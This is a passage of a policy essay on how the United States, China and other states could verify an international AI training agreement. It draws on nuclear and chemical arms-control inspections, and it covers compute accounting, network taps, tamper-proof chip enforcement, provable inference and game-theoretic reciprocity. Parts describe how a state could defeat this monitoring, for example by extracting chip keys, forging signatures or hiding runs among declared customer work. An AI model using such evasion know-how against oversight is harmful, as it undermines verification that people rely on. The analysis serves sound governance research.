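| Who enters? | The other party's officials | Agency staff from many countries | The neighbour's experts and international staff |
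| Who sees the data? | The two governments | The agency; members mostly see summaries | The joint agency and the international one |
| Who judges a breach? | Each party for itself | A board of member states | The two governments and the international board |
| Who pays? | Each party | All members, with rich ones paying most | The two neighbours, plus the international agency for its own work |
| Which states can take part? | Those able to inspect in return | Almost any state | Neighbours with similar programmes |

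### How Washington and Moscow inspected each other

The INF Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other for 13 years, starting in 1988. Each side first declared its missiles, launchers and sites. The United States declared 31 sites and the Soviet Union 133, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Inspectors visited these sites to check the figures, watched the other side destroy its missiles, and came back at short notice to look for any that remained. Each side was allowed 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, a total of 185. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's former missile plants.

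Counting every type of visit, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540. The American total was probably higher because the Soviet side had more sites to check and more missiles to destroy.

Both sides also monitored each other from space. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and the treaty provided for opening the roofs of some missile shelters so that the insides were visible to satellites. A joint commission dealt with practical disputes but had no power to rule that either side had broken the treaty. It met 26 times in 13 years, and the parties agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection procedures.

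New START worked similarly. Each side declared its long-range missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads twice a year and sent notices in between when weapons moved or changed status. Each could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They used nearly all of their quotas, since 36 inspections a year for the nine years before the pandemic comes to 324. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller told reporters in 2012 that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare its own about a day later.

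To check warhead numbers, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted, as the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains. If a share *f* of all missiles carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors chose at random on *m* visits, their chance of finding at least one false declaration would be roughly

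1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

With ten visits, inspectors would have an 89% chance of catching a state that had misdeclared 20% of its missiles, but only a 40% chance if it had misdeclared 5%. Missing a violation that small is acceptable for missiles, because a few extra warheads hardly change the balance between two large arsenals. But one forbidden training run might change the balance between two AI powers, so AI inspectors would need to monitor every large site continuously instead of sampling a few.

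### What the parties lost when inspections stopped

INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but the ban on the missiles continued. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, dates American concerns about Russian violations to at least 2013. American intelligence officials later said Russia had begun developing a banned missile by the mid-2000s, after the inspectors had left. Continuing the inspections might not have exposed it, since the inspectors could visit only declared sites and a different design bureau developed the missile.

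The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and a dispute between them then kept inspections from resuming. When the United States asked to resume in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States said that these covered only specific problems at specific sites. The joint commission was the obvious place to settle the dispute, but it was made up of the two parties and could do little once Russia postponed the November meeting and then refused to set a new date.

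Russia had last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so an increase of just two would have been a violation. The State Department wrote that satellites and other national means could not supply all the information that inspections and declarations had provided. It also acknowledged that inspections and declarations would not have removed every doubt about the Russian total.

### The nuclear inspectorate

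A non-nuclear party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which it declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. IAEA inspectors compare those accounts with measurements, seals and camera recordings, and the agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

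The basic agreement is much better at checking what a state has declared than at finding what it has hidden. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in buildings at a nuclear site that inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and the agency can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

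By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a basic safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, 47 had only the basic agreement, and four had neither, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. That is good uptake for a voluntary agreement, but Iran, Egypt, Argentina and Brazil are among those without the Protocol in force. Reaching conclusions under the Protocol also takes time. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) notes that 134 states had both agreements at the end of 2022, but the IAEA had concluded for only 74 of them that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA was still evaluating the other 60 for signs of undeclared activity. An AI agreement that made the search for secret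 data centres optional would probably fail to cover the states that most needed searching, so the power to search should be in the basic agreement.

The IAEA's inspectors report what they find, but a board of 35 member states decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the board put off reporting the breach to the UN Security Council three times before doing so on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining.

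When the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely this time, because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any measure. Inspectors also know less and less about Iran's nuclear material. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that in November the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons.

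The case is a warning for AI because the United States and China both have vetoes on the Security Council. An AI agency that referred either of them to the Council could expect no binding action. Referral could still work against a smaller state, provided that both countries agreed.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger right of access than the IAEA. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. When one party demands a challenge inspection of another's site, the 41-member Executive Council can block it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

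States have not requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even in cases that seemed to warrant one. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and for years afterwards OPCW staff found gaps in its declaration. In 2018, Britain accused Russia of keeping a nerve agent programme. Governments seem to fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state, that their request would reveal their intelligence, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return. They have preferred ordinary consultations and special OPCW investigations.

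The threat of a challenge inspection can deter violations even if no inspection takes place, but such inspections have gone unused for so long that a violator may well discount the threat. The process is also slow. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, about five days altogether. That is long enough to stop a training run and delete the files, though not to hide 100,000 chips. An AI challenge inspection would therefore depend on records that the operator could not alter.

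The American and Russian inspectors, by contrast, used their quotas routinely, so no particular visit amounted to an accusation. An AI agency could copy this by letting each party request a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, which the agency's staff would carry out. Governments would find it easier to request a visit if they were expected to make several requests each year.

### Neighbours who inspect each other and admit the IAEA

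In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina were rivals, and both had uranium enrichment programmes outside international safeguards. After military rule ended, they became more open, and their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Experts from each country inspect the other's facilities, working for ABACC during an inspection and not for their own governments. Each country appoints two of ABACC's four commissioners, and the two countries share the agency's cost.

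Under another agreement signed that December, the IAEA also inspects. The two agencies coordinate visits and share some equipment, but each must reach its own conclusions. If one country seriously breaches the bilateral agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

Bilateral and IAEA inspections each make up for a weakness in the other. Argentina and Brazil know each other's programmes well and have the most to lose if the other secretly builds a bomb, while the IAEA reassures anyone who might suspect the two of covering for each other. That suspicion is plausible. In 2004 Brazil screened the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant to protect their design, and the IAEA objected even though the two countries already had a working inspection system. Brazil and the agency agreed on a way for inspectors to check the uranium without fully seeing the centrifuges.

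ABACC is weaker evidence for what bitter rivals would accept. Brazil and Argentina had already concluded that neither wanted an arms race, and their nuclear programmes were of similar size. American and Chinese leaders have not reached that conclusion about AI.

### Secrets, judgement and speed

The best argument for an agency is that other governments are more likely to believe it than to believe one of the parties. When the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and most countries had no independent finding to go by. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States had claimed there was one, and the IAEA turned out to be right. The invasion went ahead anyway, so an impartial finding may do little to restrain a great power that has already decided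 to act, but it does give other states better grounds for deciding whether to help.

Smaller states also get more from an agency. If every party inspects every other, *n* states need *n* × (*n* − 1) inspection arrangements, which is two for a pair but 380 for a group of 20. An agency needs only 20 for the same group, and a state with two data centres does not have to train its own AI inspectors to get reliable information about the others. Harack and colleagues likewise think that an institution is most valuable when three or more states have to cooperate in complicated ways. But an agency may not treat states equally, because that depends on the treaty that governs it. The IAEA inspects non-nuclear states by right but the five nuclear-weapon states only as far as they volunteer.

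Defenders of mutual inspection reply that it gives governments better control of their secrets than agency inspection does. A host knows which state its visitors work for, can escort them, and can restrict their access if the other side restricts its own. An agency's staff come from many countries, and some may secretly work for an intelligence service. American officials have acknowledged that US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. China would remember this in any negotiation.

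Secrecy can also be a reason to prefer an agency. Under mutual inspection, the inspectors openly work for the state that the host most wants to keep out. For a Chinese laboratory worried about American competitors, a Swiss or Kenyan inspector is a smaller risk than an American one. An agency can also let a host reject particular inspectors, as the IAEA does, though a state can abuse that right to exclude the most capable ones. Which form of inspection protects secrets better will depend mostly on how much human inspectors have to see.

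Mutual inspection has a clearer advantage in judging compliance, because neither party has to accept an outsider's ruling on its own conduct. This matters a great deal to an American administration that rejects "globalist" control. Each party also decides for itself when the other has gone too far. But the two governments can disagree indefinitely, as Washington and Moscow did over whether Russia could exempt its sites.

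Under mutual inspection, a state that is refused access can also refuse access in return immediately, but the United States waited more than seven months after Russia's refusal before withholding its twice-yearly data. In June 2023 it also stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, though it kept sending notices of missile launches. The IAEA's board was slower, taking 15 months to report its finding on Iran. Both responses were too slow for a training run that might finish in three months. An AI agreement would need a deadline measured in days, after which a refusal to admit inspectors counted as a breach.

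### Three layouts for AI

An agreement between the United States and China alone could start soonest. American inspectors entered their first Soviet missile base less than seven months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty. The chemical weapons inspectorate began work more than four years after its convention opened for signature, mostly because it had to wait for enough states to ratify the convention.

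The two governments would have to set inspection quotas with care. Suppose the United States declares 90 large data centres and China 30, and each may make 18 visits a year. American inspectors could visit 60% of the Chinese sites each year, but Chinese inspectors only 20% of the American ones. China would want a quota based on the number of sites or chips, or permanent monitors at every site.

A larger difficulty is that American and Chinese companies also use data centres in other countries. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem, since the United States had missile facilities in five western European countries and the Soviet Union had them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Those countries agreed to admit the other side's inspectors. The United Arab Emirates could similarly let Chinese inspectors into an American company's data centre. But the missiles belonged to the superpowers,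 whereas many chips abroad belong to local companies. Host governments would be opening their own companies' property to foreign inspectors, with no right to inspect anything in return. They might agree in exchange for chips, but the deal would closely resemble the unequal bargain that many of them resent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

One agency for all states would remove that inequality, at least formally, and could inspect places closed to the two rivals. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan, although it does not treat Taiwan as a member state. An AI agency might count chips at Taiwanese factories under a similar arrangement, whereas Taipei is unlikely to admit inspectors from Beijing. But the two states whose participation matters most would also have to concede the most. Each would have to open its leading laboratories to staff it did not choose and let a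 board of other governments judge the results. The United States is very unlikely to accept that at present, and a universal agency without it would not have adequate coverage.

The remaining option is for the United States and China to inspect each other while an agency inspects everyone else. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this, since their joint technical body would work alongside independent American and Chinese checks. This arrangement could satisfy Washington and Beijing while covering the data centres they use abroad. But other states would be inspected without learning whether the United States and China were keeping their own promises.

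One possible remedy draws on ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency. Staff from an international agency could accompany American and Chinese inspectors, confirm that each visit took place with the agreed access, and publish whether either side objected. They would not need to see code or training data. China and the United States already admit international inspectors to chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites, so this would be a modest step for both.

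The two systems would also need common accounts of chips. If an American supplier ships 50,000 chips to India, those chips should come off the American declaration and appear in India's declaration to the agency. If Washington and Beijing did not share their declarations with the agency, it could not tell whether all 50,000 had arrived or 10,000 had gone missing on the way. At a minimum, both governments would have to give the agency their export figures and let it question the suppliers.

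## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Inspectors who confirm that a data centre has kept to a training limit may also learn how a company there trains its models, or which chips do military work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises their argument that states need enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that they could exploit in a later crisis or war.

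The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. Daley stresses that neither number came from technical experts. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and more inspections also meant more chances to spy. The treaty the two sides signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

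The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Satellites can count missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter, by contrast, may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. Daley puts AI between the two. A large training cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, but the same chips may also serve customers and an intelligence agency. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) also point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace on the chip.

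### One training run, step by step

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP. A company declares a 60-day run on 20,000 H100 chips in a data centre that holds 50,000. If the chips average half their peak speed, the run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about half the cap. The other party to the treaty wants to know whether the declaration is true and whether the company is using the other 30,000 chips for a larger run.

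Inspectors first count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could be done immediately if the host lets them in. The count shows how much training the site could do, but also how much computing power the state could mobilise in an emergency. Chips could instead report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. This would require no visits and could reveal only a rough position. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could fake the location.

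The company then declares what every chip did. Over 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 4.5 million chip-days, which the company might divide as follows.

| Declared use | Chip-days | Training the chips could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run | 1.2 million | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Serving customers | 3.0 million | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Maintenance and idle time | 0.2 million | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
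| Unexplained | 0.1 million | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

This method is called compute accounting. The time declared as customer service is a much larger concern than the unexplained time, because it would be enough for a forbidden run on its own, while the unexplained time would allow only about 4% of one. The declaration also reveals to a rival how the company divides its chips between research and business.

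The company files cryptographic commitments so that evaluators can check its declaration later. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file, such as the training code or a saved copy of the model, and it doesn't reveal what the file contains. If the company later shows the file to an evaluator, the evaluator can recalculate the string and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

Network monitoring helps test a company's claim that its chips are serving customers. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Devices called network taps could record the traffic between chips and make commitments about it, which inspectors would compare with the company's declaration. The traffic could include parts of the model, so the taps must not pass on its contents. Even its volume and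 timing could reveal how the company spreads work across chips, which is valuable engineering knowledge.

A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and outside links fast enough to send text replies but too slow to train efficiently with other groups. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the code, so little secret information would leak. However, the owner could no longer switch those chips to a large training run when customer demand was low.

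Partial re-running is more exact. Evaluators choose stretches of the logged work and repeat the calculations from a saved copy of the model to see whether the results match. This shows that the declared code and data produced the declared model, but it requires access to the code, data and model, which are the company's most valuable secrets. The re-running would therefore take place in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and could guard. Neither side could take the data out, but if the centre's security failed, the rival could obtain the whole model.

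The other party then receives a report showing only whether the site kept the rule. Weekly reports can still give away more than compliance. Daley warns that a series of such reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. The reports also cover only the chips that inspectors know about. To find hidden chips, states would have to track chips from the factory and rely on intelligence and whistleblowers.

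### What the technical studies found

Harack and colleagues make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to cover that work. On these assumptions, they conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify because inspectors would have to examine mobile devices that armies want to keep secret.

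The time needed to deploy monitoring equipment depends mainly on where it sits. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Harack and colleagues think that separate devices, such as network taps, might be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are still unclear. Such devices can use older manufacturing methods, which makes it easier for rivals to build or check them together.

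Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with partial re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

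Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so the system could survive the failure of one. But they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but their results are less certain. A whistleblower programme works only if someone involved is willing to talk, and a state could staff a secret project with loyal people.

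*Mechanisms to Verify* is more cautious about timing, concluding that most of the methods it surveys need years of research. It also concludes that power use alone probably could not distinguish training from other work when a state is trying to mislead inspectors. In the meantime, it expects that physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for the missing technical methods. Harack and colleagues rely less on people. They think personnel-based checks could be set up fairly quickly, but that security problems and possible unreliability make them less suited to supporting an agreement on their own.

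### Chips that enforce a jointly agreed rule

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would enforce rules as well as monitor compliance. Its designers propose a secure processor beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor would examine the instructions going to and from the chip and block any that broke the rule, such as those that would have the chip join a training run above the cap. It would disable the chip if anyone tampered with the enclosure. Ammann, who helped develop the proposal, and Hastings-Woodhouse would let an agreed number of authorised parties change the rule through software updates, so the limit could keep up with the technology without new hardware.

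*Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of this device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Getting rivals to trust the same device is harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rival blocs could each make a security processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw planted by one bloc would then have to get past the other's processor.

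International staff would also watch the factories and take apart about one finished device in a thousand. With random sampling, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

Randomly inspecting 0.1% of chips gives a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip if there are 1,000, and over 99% if there are 5,000, but only 0.1% if there is just one. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training run, which would need a large number of compromised chips. It is much less likely to detect someone copying a powerful model out of the system, which may take only one compromised chip.

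Enforcement by chip also intrudes further on sovereignty, since a state outvoted on a new rule might find its own data centres blocked by it. China already distrusts much weaker versions of the idea. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A design that both sides built and could inspect would partly answer that objection, but Beijing would still be accepting a switch it could not control alone.

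### What engineers have built since

Small systems now exist for parts of the process. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot at the firm that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. This is better than letting a company test its own product, but a few racks are far smaller than a site with 50,000 chips.

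Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released another prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. It produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, without revealing the model's parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested it on a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. A checker needs about 17 seconds to verify a reply of roughly 1,000 tokens. Producing the proof adds about 72 times the work of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. If an operator had to prove one randomly chosen reply in a thousand, the extra work would be about 7%, which might be acceptable under a treaty. FlashProve could then support the claim that certain chips were serving customers with an approved model, but it can't show that other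 chips were idle. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the published method, the formal proofs and the working code match exactly.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Usable now | Needs physical access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Depends on what staff will reveal |
| Security features in AI chips | On some leading chips | May not resist a determined state |
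| Network taps and re-running | Pilot systems | Unproven at large sites |
| Proof of which model replied | Prototype | Very expensive |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal | Both sides must trust its security |
| Chips that enforce a rule | Proposal, with some existing components | Trust in the factory and in whoever changes the rule |

Many of these methods also depend on cryptography, which may be less secure than their designers assumed. In December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that American agencies and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to newer encryption after recent advances. A state that could forge digital signatures could make a chip appear to report honestly, and one that broke the encryption on stored logs could read the operator's secrets. A verification system would need to be able to replace its cryptography quickly, including on chips sealed against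 tampering.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that improvements in monitoring can make an agreement less likely. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Better analysis of the monitoring data helps each side detect undeclared runs, but it also reveals other things about the inspected state. That state must consider what a rival could learn from stored records with the tools available five years later, so it restricts what it provides. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which the treaty's opponents in the inspecting state use to demand more access. Their demands make the inspected state more worried about spying.

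The history of nuclear testing supports the point about domestic opponents. A state can muffle the seismic signal of an explosion by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Seismology had improved greatly by 1999, yet doubts about verification were still among the reasons the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run the system must be able to find, and how soon.

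The argument is weaker as a general rule about technology. Some methods, such as slow connections between groups of chips, reveal little however clever the analyst is. Daley also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that expects a short lead to become permanent would refuse to give any warning, and neither better monitoring nor greater secrecy would change that.

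Daley's remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley also wants a trusted panel to test claims about possible evasion and publish its conclusions but not the methods, so that an opponent could not present every imaginable trick as fatal. He cites research that has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

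Filtering what inspectors see works equally well whether countries inspect each other or an international agency inspects them, as long as instruments do the checking. A network tap that releases only "yes" or "no" reveals no more to an American official than to a Swiss one. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that would measure plutonium from weapons in a closed container and show inspectors only whether it passed, but they never put it into use.

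What people learn is harder to filter. An American engineer who walks through a Chinese data centre will remember its cooling and cabling, and works for the government best able to use that knowledge. The US government can also combine each answer with its own satellite images and intercepted messages, and Daley concedes that no agreed safeguard could prevent this. An agency has fewer sources of its own and can choose inspectors from states without large AI companies. But it needs one filter between the site and the agency and another between the agency and its members. It must also persuade all its members to trust the equipment, whereas under a bilateral agreement only two governments need to trust it. Filtering therefore protects secrets better under an agency if the second filter works, but two rivals could probably agree on the equipment sooner.

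### "We can't verify"

In September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, rejected the idea of agreeing a slowdown with China. He said on Fox News that China had already refused to slow down and that it would be impossible to check any promise it made. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was still open to some cooperation, since Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reported that in May he had said limited talks on common interests were worthwhile.

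Supporters of restraint partly agree with him about the present. On 28 July 2026, people at the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodo replied that verification is possible and that research teams were already building it. The reply is informative about what exists, but Amodo and Lucid develop this technology and would benefit from the investment it calls for.

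Independent supporters of the research have more reservations. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that pacing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the government to speed up work on verification because it would be useful if an agreement became necessary and little would be lost if it didn't. nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, also supports the work, but concedes that governments currently prefer faster AI development and that being able to verify a limit probably won't change this by itself.

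Sacks is broadly right about a detailed rule on what large data centres may compute, which Harack and colleagues also consider unverifiable today, but he is wrong about cruder promises. If two states agreed to shut down their largest known data centres, inspectors and satellites could check that fairly easily. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, thinks that a pause on training today would probably have to take this form, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. An agreement now would therefore stop many useful services as well as the forbidden training, which makes either government much less likely to sign.

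China also has doubts about American compliance. Before the September summit, the state-linked account 玉渊谭天 wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies, according to the Associated Press. This demand is fair because the White House Accord with American companies is voluntary. A monitoring system that worked in both countries would help each government meet the other's objection, and the United States could start by testing one at home.

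### What a count of training compute misses

Even if all these checks succeed, they could still miss a dangerous model, because a fixed cap on training compute goes out of date as developers find more efficient methods. Baker and colleagues treat choosing an effective rule as a separate problem from verifying compliance with it.

Reasoning models create a different gap because they do more computation during use, generating long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce 1,000 tokens. Generating 100,000 tokens on the same question takes 100 times as much computation and may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, even though its training compute has not changed. The slow connections that stop chips from training together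 would not prevent this either, because they are designed to allow ordinary use.

The parties could lower the cap on training compute and monitor how much computing power each company uses to run its models. That would cover more of the danger, but it would bring inspectors into the daily work of banks, hospitals and armies. The parties could also measure the models directly. According to thezvi, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's figures are for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, so they would miss much of the same progress that the cap misses. The parties would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of the training data. And a government that honestly reported its best score would reveal to its rival how far ahead or behind it was.

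## Reciprocity as enforcement between equals

Inspectors may find that a state has exceeded an agreed cap on AI training, but they can't make it stop, and no court or police force could compel the United States or China. An agreement between the two would rely on reciprocity, with each complying mainly because the other would stop if it didn't. Suppose both countries cap their training runs and admit inspectors. If China closes three data centres to American inspectors, the United States closes three of its own to Chinese inspectors. If China exceeds the cap, American companies may exceed it too. The arrangement can last as long as both governments prefer mutual restraint to no agreement and neither is too tempted by short-term gains.

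### The right to stop complying

Treaty law allows this response. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Training a model far above the cap would qualify, but filing a report a week late probably would not.

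When a treaty has many parties, the others may respond to a breach by agreeing unanimously to suspend or end it, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend its duties towards the violator alone. The second option is little use for a training cap, because a state cannot exceed the cap towards one country and keep to it towards the rest. Article 60 therefore also lets any party suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every party, and disarmament is the usual example. If India broke an AI cap, the United States could lawfully stop observing it too, and China would face new American models even though China had kept to the cap.

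The default procedure is also slow. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. A forbidden training run could be over by then. Negotiators can avoid this delay by writing a faster procedure into the treaty, since Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach.

Countermeasures are a milder response. A wronged state may temporarily break one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer to get the wrongdoer to meet its obligations again. The response must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and it may not involve force. The United States described its withholding of New START data in 2023 as a countermeasure. A government needs no such justification for an unfriendly act that no treaty forbids, such as refusing to sell chips.

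A threat to respond proportionately is easier to believe than a threat to abandon the whole agreement. But closing three data centres may not outweigh what a cheater gains from one successful training run.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Game theorists study this problem as a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, each government either complies or cheats. Its payoff depends on what both do:

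- *T*, the temptation, is what a government gets if it cheats while the other complies.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both comply.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat.

A government does best when it cheats while the other complies (*T*), next best when both comply (*R*), worse when both cheat (*P*), and worst when it complies while the other cheats. The discount factor, δ, measures a government's patience. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now.

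Suppose each government complies until the other cheats and then never complies again. Complying brings *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the bound is 2/4, or 0.5, so even a fairly impatient government would comply. If the temptation rises to 20 and nothing else changes, the bound is 17/19, or about 0.89.

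The model suggests that reciprocity is moderately durable. A new president who dislikes the agreement still faces the same loss if the other side stops complying. But a leader who expects to leave office soon, or who thinks the agreement will collapse anyway, will put less weight on later rounds. A more serious limitation is that the threat to stop complying works only between states that can hurt each other by doing so. The United States would not worry much if Kenya threatened to exceed a training cap.

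### A lead that lasts

The model assumes that a government can punish the other after discovering that it has cheated. With AI, the cheater might gain a lead so large that the other side could never catch up or retaliate effectively. Let *q* be the chance that one breach brings a permanent lead, so that the cheater receives *T* for ever. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[(1 − *q*)(*T* − *P*)].

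With the first set of numbers, a *q* of 0.25 raises the bound from 0.5 to about 0.67. A *q* of 0.5 raises it to 1, which no discount factor can reach because every government values the present at least slightly more than the future. Patience then cannot sustain cooperation. If the temptation is 20, a *q* of just over 0.1 raises the bound to 1.

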